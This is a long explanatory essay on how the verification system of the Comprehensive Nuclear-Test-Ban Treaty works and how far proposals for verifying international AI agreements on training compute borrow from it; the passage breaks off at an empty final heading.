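# What AI governance proposals borrow from the verification system of the nuclear test ban treaty

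## How the nuclear test ban treaty is verified

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which opened for signature in September 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. Although the treaty has never entered into force, its monitoring system already operates. Sensors on every continent send data around the clock to Vienna, where an international staff analyses them and passes the results to governments. This example of verification operating before a treaty takes effect has interested people who want international monitoring of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and some of their proposals name the CTBT as a model.

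### The ban and the 44 states

Article I of the *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1996) obliges each party not to carry out any nuclear explosion, military or civilian, and to prevent any on territory it controls. The article sets no minimum size for a banned explosion. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) read the ban as "zero yield". According to *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball, all five take it to cover any test that produces a self-sustaining fission chain reaction. Subcritical tests, which stay short of that point, remain legal. During the negotiations, India objected to allowing these tests and to the lack of any timetable for disarmament.

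The treaty enters into force 180 days after all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have ratified it. The list consists of the states that belonged to the Conference on Disarmament (the Geneva forum that negotiated the text) in June 1996, took part in that year's session, and appeared in International Atomic Energy Agency tables of countries with power or research reactors. The drafters used reactors as a rough sign that a country had the means to work towards a bomb. The list includes every state that has nuclear weapons today, along with many that have none, such as Bangladesh and Peru.

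The treaty requires all 44 states to ratify because a test ban achieves little without the states able to test, and because governments in 1996 did not want to bind themselves while a rival stayed free. In the foreword to Johnson's *Unfinished Business* (2009), a history of the negotiations, Patricia Lewis writes that states accepted this burden because they believed the treaty could not win agreement any other way. *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties*, an opinion piece in The Strategist, calls the clause a strategic error. India had said that it would not join but would let others adopt the treaty, and the clause then meant that the treaty could not take effect for anyone without India's ratification. These two views are compatible, since the clause may well have been necessary to agree on a text in 1996, but it also allowed any one of the 44 governments to block the treaty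 permanently.

No one has found an acceptable way around the treaty's rule for entering into force. *The CTBT at 25 and Beyond* (Giovannini, 2021) reviews several proposals, including a new treaty with a softer rule and a declaration by the ratifying states that the treaty is in force among themselves. Russia and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, rejected these proposals because a treaty in force on those terms would leave out nuclear-armed states that chose not to join.

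### Where the treaty stands in late 2026

Almost every state has signed the treaty. Tonga's ratification on 7 July 2026 brought the totals to 188 signatories and 179 ratifications, according to the CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* (2026). (The CTBTO is the organisation that will implement the treaty, though for now its Preparatory Commission in Vienna uses the name.) Nine of the 44 states that must ratify the treaty before it can enter into force have not done so. Giovannini counted eight in 2021: the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel, which have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have not signed. Russia became the ninth when it withdrew its ratification in 2023. The Arms Control Association notes that Russia did this to "mirror" the position of the United States, whose Senate had refused consent in 1999. Russia is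 still a signatory, so it has a duty not to act against the treaty's object or purpose.

The moratorium on testing has held even as hopes of ratification have faded. There have been more than 2,000 nuclear explosions, but only North Korea has clearly tested in this century. The moratorium is now under strain. In late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*), and President Trump accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which both deny. Early in 2026 the US government accused China of setting off a very small nuclear explosion at its old Lop Nur test site in June 2020. Speaking for the Arms Control Association in October, Kimball called the available seismic data on that event inconclusive. In his September speech he said that the administration had taken no active steps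 towards explosive testing this year, though he believed it was still exploring its options. *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes funding problems that threaten the monitoring work.

The Lop Nur dispute arises because the treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, but sensors can't reliably detect the smallest ones. *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Chalmers and Wingo, 2024) cites an estimate by the US National Academy of Sciences that a state wanting 90% confidence of escaping the seismic network would have to keep an underground test below the force of 100 tons of conventional explosive. That is tiny for a warhead, but the test would still violate the treaty. Remote data may never settle an accusation about a test that small, though inspectors on the ground might.

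### The four elements of verification

Article IV of the treaty provides for four means of checking compliance. *Navigating the CTBTO*, by Mayhew and Höfter, explains that the signatories set up the Preparatory Commission in 1996 so that this verification system would be ready on the day the treaty takes effect. The commission's staff, the Provisional Technical Secretariat, has been building and running the system since then.

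The International Monitoring System detects signs of explosions by picking up seismic waves, underwater sound, low-frequency sound and radioactivity. Of its 337 planned facilities, 307 had been certified by July 2026. Its International Data Centre in Vienna collects and analyses the data and makes the raw signals and the results available to member states.

The treaty's consultation and clarification procedure lets governments ask a state to explain itself. A worried government should, "whenever possible", use this procedure before requesting an inspection, but the treaty does not require it to.

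In an on-site inspection, an international team searches the area where a suspicious event took place. The inspection's sole purpose is to establish whether a nuclear explosion occurred there and, as far as possible, to gather facts about who was responsible.

Confidence-building measures are voluntary notices of large chemical explosions, such as quarry blasts, whose seismic signals could resemble those of a nuclear test. The notices prevent some false alarms and help technicians calibrate the stations.

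Of these four, consultation and clarification has received the least preparation, although most suspicions would go there first. A government can question the suspected state directly, and the state must answer within 48 hours. It can also ask the Director-General, who heads the secretariat, for any relevant information the secretariat holds. Or it can send the question through the Executive Council, which has 51 member states. The Council has 24 hours to forward the question, the suspected state has 48 hours to reply, and the Council has another 24 hours to pass the reply back, so the exchange takes at most four days. If the government finds the answer inadequate, it can have the Council ask again and, after that, call for a Council meeting, which may recommend measures against the suspected state.

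When a state raises a question through the Council, all other members learn of the question and the reply, so a government may find it harder to admit an embarrassing accident than it would in a private call. Chalmers and Wingo studied how similar procedures fared under the conventions on chemical and biological weapons and concluded that states build confidence behind the scenes more easily than they resolve concerns in public. They also think the procedure could be abused, because the article allows almost any request, including a vexatious one. They suggest that nuclear-armed signatories start now with informal steps, such as voluntary declarations about their old test sites and visits to them.

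Suppose the ground shakes near one of those sites after the treaty has entered into force. Seismic stations in several countries record the waves and send their readings to the International Data Centre in Vienna, which works out the place, time and strength of the event and sends the results to member states. The Centre does not judge whether anyone broke the treaty. Specialists at one member state's national data centre compare the results with satellite images and other information their government has collected itself, and they suspect a test. Their government asks the host state for an explanation and is told within 48 hours that the tremor was an earthquake. Unconvinced, it requests an inspection, citing the monitoring data, its own technical evidence or both. The Director-General then asks the host state to explain the event and passes any answer to the Executive Council, which must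 vote within 96 hours of the inspection request. If at least 30 of the Council's 51 members approve, an inspection team arrives in the country within six days of the request. All member states receive its report, and the Council considers whether a violation took place.

At present this process stops at national governments. Stations voluntarily transmit data and the data centre analyses it, but Giovannini points out that members cannot use the treaty's clarification procedure or request an inspection until the treaty is in force. They can still raise a concern through ordinary diplomacy. In the Lop Nur case, the United States made its accusation, China denied it, and nobody had the right to send inspectors.

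### What AI monitoring would watch

A nuclear test is a single event that shakes the ground, while training a powerful AI model takes months of computation inside a building. Proposals for monitoring AI training focus on the computing equipment and the amount of computation.

The equipment consists of AI chips, processors that perform very large numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing capacity of an H100, a chip NVIDIA introduced in 2022, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. Developers install these chips by the thousand in data centres, which need a lot of power and cooling. In a training run, a cluster of these chips adjusts a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, by processing a huge amount of text and other data.

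Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into the model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. There are two ways to estimate the total. From the side of the model, a common rule for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens,

where a token is a word or a piece of one. From the side of the hardware,

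training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds of running time.

Training a model with a trillion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens takes roughly 10^26 FLOP by the first formula. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and a real run might achieve 40% of that, so by the second formula the same job would need about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. The second formula matters most to an inspector, who can use the number of chips at a site and how long they ran to put a ceiling on the training compute without seeing the model.

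A compute threshold is a rule that begins to apply once training compute passes a stated number. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Governments worry about what a model might be able to do, such as help to design a pathogen or break into computer networks, but capability is hard to write into a rule. Tests can measure it only once a model exists, they can miss abilities that a better prompt would bring out, and experts disagree about which tests count. Compute is a single number that a developer can work out before a run begins. It also tracks capability fairly well, since models trained with similar methods tend to improve predictably as compute grows. Large amounts of compute also require large amounts of hardware, which is difficult to hide.

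Compute becomes a less reliable measure of capability over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less of it. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year (an illustrative rate), an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in a little over three years, and a threshold fixed at 10^26 would no longer cover it. Regulators can lower the threshold, but they then have to monitor many more runs, on smaller clusters that are easier to conceal. The test ban treaty doesn't have this problem, because what counts as a nuclear explosion does not change from year to year.

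### Three grades of borrowing

Writers on AI governance mention many treaties, but not every mention reflects a substantial link. It helps to sort the links to the test ban treaty into three grades. The examples here are invented.

A proposal borrows explicitly when it names the treaty or its organisation and takes a stated feature from it. For example, a paper might call for a technical secretariat for AI whose staff should start building a register of chips as soon as governments have signed, citing the Preparatory Commission in Vienna as the model. A reader can compare the feature with the original and check whether it would work in the same way.

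A passing citation mentions the treaty as a precedent, but no part of the proposal is based on it. For example, an opinion article might list the test ban alongside the Antarctic Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as proof that rivals can agree on something, then propose a licensing scheme that has no counterpart in any of them.

A proposal merely resembles the treaty's verification system if its design is similar but it never mentions the treaty. For example, a third author might propose power meters at every large data centre, all reporting to one international hub, without referring to nuclear testing. The design resembles the International Monitoring System, but it is just as similar to the network through which the world's weather services pool their readings. The author may have had either system in mind, or neither.

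## Which AI proposals name the treaty

Writers on the verification of AI agreements made little use of the test ban treaty between 2023 and 2025. One study drew a small lesson from it, and two later works each cited it once without building on it. Writers looking for a model more often turned to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear material is not used in weapons, and to the Chemical Weapons Convention.

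### Baker's study of nuclear verification

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) draws on half a century of nuclear arms control to examine whether states could check each other's compliance with an AI treaty. It sorts nuclear agreements into three classes.

Nonproliferation treaties, chiefly the Non-Proliferation Treaty, commit states without nuclear weapons never to acquire them. Those states declare their nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors check the declarations with measurements, seals and cameras. Arms limitation treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) cap missiles, bombers or warheads. The earliest of these relied on satellites alone, because the Soviet Union feared that inspectors would spy. Later ones added data exchanges and 10 to 28 inspections a year. Test bans forbid some or all nuclear explosions and rely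 mostly on distant sensors for verification.

Baker counts four test bans. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 bans tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Two American-Soviet treaties limit the size of underground explosions, one for weapons tests and one for peaceful uses such as digging canals. The fourth is the 1996 treaty. Only the 1996 treaty and the one on peaceful explosions provide for on-site inspections. For the earlier bans, states relied mainly on their own sensors.

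The International Monitoring System could grow while the treaty's ratification stalled, partly because a government needs no treaty to host a sensor on its own land. The system's fairly low cost also helped. Baker puts the CTBTO's verification budget at about $100 million in 2020, compared with about $150 million for the IAEA's verification work in 2022.

The study lists the International Monitoring System among "national technical means", the usual term for a state's own monitoring tools, such as satellites. But the system differs from those tools in a way that matters for AI, because every member state can see its stations' readings. A country with no satellites can study the same signals as the United States. By contrast, a government that photographs a rival's missile base can keep the picture to itself, and other governments have to take its word for what the picture shows.

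Baker judges how well each class of verification has worked by looking for violations it missed. The strongest system in each class has no known major failures, but some weaker predecessors failed badly. Under its older agreements, the IAEA checked only the facilities that states declared, and it missed secret ones in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Iraq came close to building a bomb, doing some of the work in buildings next to those inspectors visited. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, governments negotiated the Additional Protocol, a new type of agreement that lets inspectors look for undeclared sites.

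Baker finds no clear violation of any of the test bans, but the bans have faced few hard trials. The main doubtful case is the "Vela incident" of 1979, when a party to the 1963 treaty may have tested a weapon, long before the present monitoring network existed. The network has detected all six of North Korea's known tests. However, North Korea never signed the 1996 treaty, and it announced its tests, so these detections are weak evidence that the system would catch a test a government tried to hide.

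Baker accepts that the public would not know about a well-kept secret, but argues that few nuclear secrets last, because states want the deterrence and prestige of being known to have the bomb. This argument is persuasive for a country's first weapon, but much less so for a very small test by an established nuclear power, which has little to gain from publicity. The United States has alleged a test of this kind at Lop Nur.

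### What Baker concludes for AI

Baker considers only rules on AI training runs that need very large numbers of specialised chips, and only one way to check compliance, which is to use mechanisms built into the chips. A chip might, for example, keep a tamper-evident log of its activity. Inspectors would visit data centres to confirm that the chips and their mechanisms were present and intact, and would use the mechanisms to check for violations.

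Baker then asks whether AI verification would face worse objections than those states raised to nuclear verification. A difficulty counts as manageable if states adopted a nuclear verification system that faced one at least as great, and that system worked. Baker finds three main obstacles manageable by this test, provided that certain preparations come first.

One obstacle is that companies and governments may not want to reveal where their chips are or let inspectors near them. But nearly all states disclosed the locations of their civilian nuclear facilities to the IAEA, and the two superpowers told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Under New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile under a soft cover that hid their shape, so that they would not learn how the warheads worked. An AI agreement would similarly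 need a way to inspect chips without exposing the data and software on them.

Baker roughly estimates that inspections would cost about the same as the IAEA's, or less, if the rules covered only large-scale training in data centres. The chip mechanisms would also make chips more expensive to manufacture and reduce their computing power, and keeping both effects acceptable would take research.

The last obstacle is the lack of laws and precedents. Baker recommends starting with a limited verification system whose powers can expand, because the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. IAEA inspections began with research reactors and spread in the 1960s to all of a state's declared facilities. After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program, they extended to undeclared facilities in many states. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range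 missiles before inspections of long-range ones. Changes that the IAEA could adopt by majority vote came quickly, while those that each state had to ratify took years longer and still do not apply everywhere.

The study discusses the test ban treaty here, in a single short passage. States strengthened the monitoring of test bans by building many more remote stations, while the treaty itself stalled for lack of ratifications. Baker cites this as further support for the advice to build what the law already allows and extend it later. The borrowing is explicit but narrow, because the other examples would support the advice on their own and the proposed chip inspections include nothing like the treaty's sensor network or its data centre in Vienna.

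The example is also evidence against the plan it is meant to support. The treaty's verification has grown in the part that needs no access to a suspected state's territory, while on-site inspection is still unavailable. Chip mechanisms depend on inspectors entering data centres, so they look more like on-site inspection.

A larger doubt is how much of a burden states would accept. They accepted intrusive nuclear inspections after seeing what nuclear weapons could do. Baker concedes that AI security was a fairly low priority when the study appeared, and that governments would probably tolerate less for it. A burden that was manageable in the nuclear case could therefore be too heavy for AI, unless governments come to fear AI to a similar degree. AI inspectors would also have to find out what a computer had been used for, which nuclear inspectors never had to do. Baker sees no obvious nuclear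 model for that task, so AI researchers would have to develop the methods themselves.

### The later citations

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect forbidden training runs or data centres, and gives a historical precedent for each. It mentions the CTBTO once, in passing, along with the body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, as a precedent for inspecting chip factories. The paper notes that a member state could request an inspection covering up to 1,000 square kilometres, but its proposed method, in which inspectors visit a known factory to count machines and sample chips, is not based on the CTBTO's inspections.

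The treaty would have fit better in the same paper's discussion of remote sensing. There, Wasil and colleagues cite the IAEA's use of satellite pictures and a private group's images of new tunnels at Lop Nur. They do not mention the International Monitoring System, although it is the largest international network ever built to detect treaty violations from a distance.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. One article forbids parties to interfere with each other's national technical means, in words taken from the 1972 treaty on missile defences. The draft names the 1996 test ban treaty once, in its notes on precedents, as one of three later agreements with similar language.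 This too is a passing citation, since the article would read the same without it.

The draft relies more on two older test bans. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons, as a precedent for a numerical limit on training compute. When they discuss registering the largest chip clusters first and smaller ones later, they mention the 1963 treaty, whose drafters left out underground tests because they were hard to detect. The 1974 treaty is a closer match for a compute cap than the 1996 treaty, because it permits tests below a stated limit and the 1996 treaty permits none.

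| Source | Date | What it cites the 1996 treaty for | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | 2023 | Monitoring that grew while ratification stalled | Explicit borrowing, narrow |
| Wasil and colleagues, on verification methods | 2024 | On-site inspection, as a precedent for visits to chip factories | Passing citation |
| Scher and colleagues | 2025 | Wording on national technical means | Passing citation |

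The treaty received more attention in 2026, with a proposal from Uppsala in June, an argument by Daley in August, and pieces by Panda and McKeon and from the Lowy Institute in September. These deal with parts of the treaty's system that earlier works had largely left out, such as the monitoring network, the national data centres and the work done before a treaty takes effect.

### Where other authors look

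Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) studied five cases in *Governing dual-use technologies*: the IAEA, the American-Russian START treaties on long-range nuclear arms, the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of arms and sensitive technology. They examined each one's purpose, its powers, how states govern it, and what happened when a state was suspected of breaking the rules. The test ban treaty is not among the five. It offers little evidence on these questions because it is not in force, so its executive council has never met and its inspectors have never investigated a real suspicion.

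Still, had the set included the test ban treaty, comparing it with the Biological Weapons Convention would have shown how much monitoring can achieve without legal force. The convention is in force but has no formal means of verification, and Wasil and colleagues use it as a warning, since the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme that only defectors exposed. The test ban treaty has a working monitoring system but has not entered into force.

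Some works cite other treaties. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) names the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA, along with the Chemical Weapons Convention and its inspectorate, as the strongest precedents for binding rules on AI. The survey *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) gives four examples of treaties that researchers use when they write about limits on military AI: START, the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Its examples of international institutions include the civil aviation agency and CERN, the European physics laboratory.

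Proposals for acting without a treaty can also draw on models other than the test ban. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, as a possible way for governments to share information and align their rules on computing without a formal treaty. The test ban treaty's Preparatory Commission in Vienna takes a different approach, since its members signed a treaty but began work without waiting for it to take effect.

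AI proposals probably favor the IAEA and the Chemical Weapons Convention largely because AI is also dual-use. Uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb, many chemicals have both industrial and military uses, and the same chips can run a harmless service or train a forbidden model. Inspectors therefore have to allow the materials and equipment and check how people use them. Baker lists this among the main similarities between nuclear and AI verification, along with the need to count and locate items. The test ban treaty avoids the problem by banning every nuclear explosion, whatever its purpose.

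The signals also differ. A seismic wave from a nuclear explosion is direct evidence of the banned act. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents, but finding a data centre does not show whether its chips are training a new model or running an old one. Someone who starts from that problem will naturally consider inspectors, seals and cameras before distant sensors.

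### How far a text search can go

These grades come from searching documents for the treaty's names, which can easily mislead, as the MIRI draft shows. The draft refers to the 1996 treaty only once, by its official name, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, with hyphens and no abbreviation. A search for "CTBT" therefore finds nothing, and a search for "test ban" finds the treaties of 1963 and 1974 but not the 1996 one. A search for "CTB" returns many results, but all of them refer to the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that the draft would create. Baker mostly writes "Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty", which a search for the full official name would miss. Searching reliably means trying every form of the name and reading each result in context.

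A search also cannot measure influence, since authors may arrive at a similar design without drawing on the test ban treaty. Under the MIRI draft, a state that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Scher and colleagues credit the Chemical Weapons Convention for this procedure and shorten its ten-day limit because AI develops quickly. The test ban treaty's 48-hour limit would have suited them better, but they do not cite it there. They also want governments to start tracking chips before the agreement takes effect. This resembles the work of the Provisional Technical Secretariat, except that national governments would do most of it themselves.

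Finally, the works in the table are not independent. Peter Barnett is an author of both 2024 papers and the MIRI draft. Akash Wasil, Tom Reed and Jack Miller also worked on both 2024 papers, and the one on verification methods cites Baker's study and acknowledges suggestions from Baker. If a few people who read each other's work happen to know the IAEA better than the CTBTO, several papers will share that gap. The searches support the claim that this group of researchers made little use of the treaty before 2026. They cannot show that anyone considered it as a model and rejected it.

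## Technical and institutional work before a treaty is in force

From 1976 to 1996, seismologists from both sides of the Cold War designed a network to monitor a complete test ban and tried it out on a growing scale, all before there was a treaty. Once the treaty opened for signature, the Preparatory Commission in Vienna took over and began to build the real network. So far, AI proposals have drawn more on the seismologists' work than on the commission's.

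### The Group of Scientific Experts

When governments first argued about whether underground tests could be detected, they had very little shared evidence. In September 1957, the United States set off Rainier, the first underground nuclear test to keep all its radioactive products below ground. The US Atomic Energy Commission announced that seismometers had detected the 1.7-kiloton explosion at distances of no more than 400 kilometres. After scientists protested, it changed the figure to 3,700 kilometres, based on a record from Alaska that also showed many other signals of about the same size (Console, 2025, *The GSE Story*).

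The following July, experts from East and West met in Geneva to work out what a monitoring network could do. The British delegation proposed 160 to 170 land stations, which were never built. They would have correctly identified about 90% of the earthquakes that shook the ground as hard as a 5-kiloton explosion, and inspectors would have had to look into the rest. The Soviet Union expected about 20 such cases a year and the United States about 100.

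Experts continued to meet occasionally in Geneva until 1973. After the last meeting, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, two young researchers at Sweden's defence research establishment, concluded that occasional meetings would never lead to anything concrete. They wanted a permanent group with a clear mandate from governments. Sweden took the idea to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, the forerunner of the body that negotiated the treaty. The conference created the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July 1976.

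The group had to specify an international system for detecting and identifying seismic events, while the decision whether to ban tests remained with diplomats. Its work included choosing a worldwide network from existing and planned stations, working out how to send their data quickly, and describing the centres that would process the data and their costs.

Experts from 21 member states of the conference and six invited countries attended at least one of the first four sessions. The United States, the Soviet Union and allies of each took part, as did Egypt, India, Nigeria, Pakistan and Peru. Soviet and British experts missed the first session but soon joined, and China had an expert in the group by 1986. Sweden provided both of the group's long-serving chairmen, Ulf Ericsson until his death in 1982 and then Dahlman.

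Most of the work took place outside the Geneva sessions, at research institutes in many countries that ran the stations and analysed the data, largely with their own resources. The official mandate gave these scientists direct access to the diplomats, along with unusual freedom to choose the group's leaders and plan years ahead.

Technical cooperation did not resolve the political disagreements. India sent experts from the first session, and Pakistan joined soon afterwards, but neither has signed the treaty.

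### Three global trials

The group first divided the data into two levels. Level I was a short description of each signal, such as its arrival time, dominant frequency and amplitude. A typical station would report ten or more signals a day. Level II was mainly the waveform, the full recording of how the ground moved. Waveforms took up far more space, so a station would send one only when someone asked about a particular event.

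This division suited the equipment of the 1970s. In the first small trials, analysts at each station read the values off paper records by eye. National centres then compiled them into bulletins and sent them by telex over the network that the world's weather services use, at about 80 bits per second. Console notes that these trials mostly tested whether the links could carry the data, with less attention to what the data contained.

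Three much larger trials followed. The first, in 1984, still used mainly Level I data and the weather network. In August 1986 the Soviet Union proposed exchanging waveforms as well, and the second trial, in 1991, exchanged them over high-speed links, including satellites. By then daily traffic had reached 3.1 megabytes, compared with about 36 gigabytes today. Experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed the results. The third trial, from January 1995 to February 2000, replaced the four centres with a prototype of a single international centre.

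Most of the events in these trials were natural earthquakes, which gave the group a steady, free supply of signals on which to practise finding and locating events. Earthquake records also reveal far less than records of weapons tests. An AI trial would lack this advantage because the obvious thing to practise on is a real training run, whose records contain commercial or military secrets.

The third trial overlapped with the treaty negotiations, which began in January 1994. That March the group reported to the negotiators on seismic monitoring and its plans for the trial, which included 58 primary stations and 93 auxiliary ones. The treaty kept this two-part structure and the single data centre, but it has 50 primary stations that send data continuously and 120 auxiliary ones that supply data on request. The negotiators then modelled the networks for underwater sound, low-frequency sound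 and radioactivity on the seismic one.

In August 1996, a month before the treaty opened for signature, the group delivered a report on what the trial meant for the treaty's seismic network. The trial continued for more than three years so that the new staff in Vienna could take over a working system. Dahlman also moved to the commission and chaired its working group on verification.

### The Preparatory Commission

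The treaty creates the CTBTO only when it enters into force. Mayhew and Höfter explain that, to have the verification system ready by then, the signatories passed a resolution in November 1996 establishing the Preparatory Commission as an interim organisation.

States become members of the commission by signing the treaty and do not need to ratify it. The United States and China are therefore members although neither has ratified, and Russia remained a member after it withdrew its ratification.

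All the signatories sit in the commission's main body, which tries to decide by consensus. One working group handles budgets and administration, and another handles verification. The verification group's meetings last about ten days and bring in technical experts from national capitals. The commission appoints an Executive Secretary to run the Provisional Technical Secretariat, whose staff are international civil servants.

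The signatories pay for this work through compulsory contributions. Each state's share follows the scale that the United Nations uses for its own budget, adjusted for the difference in membership. The budget normally rises only with inflation. The commission collected more than 90% of what it was owed in both 2022 and 2023, though some states have been in arrears for many years. A state that has not paid in full within a year of the request loses its vote, unless the commission accepts that the reasons are beyond the state's control. States can also make voluntary contributions.

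While the treaty is not in force, the secretariat may install and certify stations, receive and analyse their data, and send the results to the signatories. It trains technicians from member states, drafts the operating manuals and rehearses inspections, as it did at Gyöngyös in Hungary in June 2024. If a state tests a nuclear weapon, the commission can call an emergency meeting and use the secretariat's data to assess what happened.

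Until the test ban treaty is in force, no one can ask the secretariat to inspect a real site, or use the treaty's procedure for making a suspected state answer questions.

Provisional status has also caused a dispute over maintenance funding. The commission started quickly by taking over some existing national stations, but equipment at some of the older ones is now becoming obsolete. Mayhew and Höfter report that some signatories oppose full maintenance before the treaty takes effect because they consider the stations to be deployed only provisionally, to show that they qualify. Others reply that neglecting the stations now will lead to much higher costs later, and that the stations already produce valuable data. The network has taken nearly thirty years to build and is still not complete.

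An AI body with the same status could face this argument sooner, because a monitoring device designed for one generation of chips might need replacing within a few years, while seismometers can do useful work for decades. Governments that regard the whole system as temporary may not want to pay for the next version.

### The record on North Korea

North Korea's nuclear tests are the best evidence that the provisional system works. The network detected all six, which took place in 2006, 2009, 2013, 2016 (two tests) and 2017. It detected the first even though the explosion was probably smaller than one kiloton and the network was far from complete.

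The network had less success in proving that the explosions were nuclear. Analysts can use seismic waves to tell an explosion from an earthquake, but a large enough chemical explosion produces waves similar to those of a nuclear one. The clearest proof is radioactive gas that leaks from the test site. About two weeks after the 2006 test, a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada picked up traces of radioactive xenon. The 2009 test was larger, yet the network detected no radioactive gas from it. After the 2013 test, xenon took more than seven weeks to reach a station in Japan. These gaps mattered little because North Korea announced its tests. If a government had denied testing, sending inspectors to search the ground for radioactivity might have been the only way to settle the matter.

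The record is therefore evidence that a body without a treaty in force can run a global detection system for decades and give all its members the same information. It is much weaker evidence of how such a system would perform if a government tried to hide a test.

### Joint testing for AI

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, wants a similar programme of technical testing for AI. The article considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and allow some monitoring of them. Daley's wider concern is that monitoring can reassure one side while exposing the other's secrets. Joint testing is meant to give both sides the same technical facts before they commit to negotiating positions.

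The tests would involve government agencies, AI companies, chip makers, cloud providers, hardware security specialists and independent scientists. Participants would assess what a proposed monitoring system can detect, what else it reveals, and how quickly it gives warning. Daley suggests starting with unofficial exercises, or with separate national ones run in parallel. Participants should use threats agreed in advance, disclose who paid for the tests, and report the uncertainty in their results. Other teams should repeat the tests. If the results could help someone cheat, a panel that both sides trust would examine the methods in private and publish its conclusions.

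Daley's second question, what a system leaks, hardly arose for the seismologists, because a seismometer in Norway can record a Russian earthquake without revealing anything about a Norwegian factory. But a device that reports how hard a company's chips are working may show a rival when the company trains its models and how often it runs into trouble. An AI trial would therefore have to test whether the monitoring system could be used for spying, as well as whether it works as a detector.

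Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts as evidence that technical testing can come before political agreement. But he calls the group an "imperfect model" because its work took two decades and took place within an existing arms control system. AI would need short testing cycles, with the methods open to revision after each one. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, it would fall by a factor of about a million in twenty years, and a compute threshold chosen at the start would be useless by then.

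The technical work did not need to take two decades. The group first met in August 1976 and delivered its first full report in March 1978, after five sessions. It then had to wait for better communications and, above all, for governments, which did not open the final negotiations until 1994. Short cycles could speed up the technical work for AI, but they would not shorten the wait for governments.

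The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is a better example of how quickly such work can move. That August, American and Soviet scientists jointly measured a US nuclear explosion at the Nevada Test Site. In September they measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan. Both governments had signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974, but the United States had not ratified it, largely because it doubted that it could check the size of Soviet explosions. The Americans preferred to bury a cable close to the explosion and measure how fast the shock wave crushed it, which depends on the explosion's force. The Soviet side preferred distant seismometers. The experiment let each side try both methods on the other's territory. In June 1990 the two governments signed a new verification protocol, and the treaty took effect that December.

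Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), who study which kinds of AI safety research rival countries could safely do together, cite this experiment as proof that cooperation was possible even during the Cold War. A newsletter post by amodo, *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, cites it along with Project Vela, an American research programme on detecting nuclear tests, which began in 1959. The post calls for many teams to build their own designs, each for checking a specific claim, so that governments have several options. Separate attempts make sense for AI because researchers do not yet know which methods will work, whereas the seismologists needed one system that everyone would use.

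Panda and McKeon (2026), who have both worked on nuclear weapons policy, also recall the experiment in *Trust, but P(verify)*. They advise people working on AI verification to prepare the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely, and to assemble technical advisers. They also propose an "expert verification exchange". In their view, the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, and even excellent technical work on AI may fail when someone has to turn it into a diplomatic agreement and a lasting institution.

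The history of the expert group supports this advice. Scientists had been meeting in Geneva for 15 years when Dahlman and Israelsson decided that meetings alone were not enough. The later group added a mandate from governments and a continuing programme of trials. Without these, an AI exchange might resemble the meetings before 1976 more than the work that followed.

The 1988 experiment is also a precedent from a different treaty. It tested ways to measure explosions allowed under the 1974 treaty, at sites both governments had agreed to open. The Group of Scientific Experts worked on the harder problem of detecting undeclared explosions. Under Daley's proposed agreement, monitors would have to measure declared training runs and find undeclared ones. A joint experiment at a willing company's data centre would help mainly with measuring declared runs.

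### Stages and deadlines

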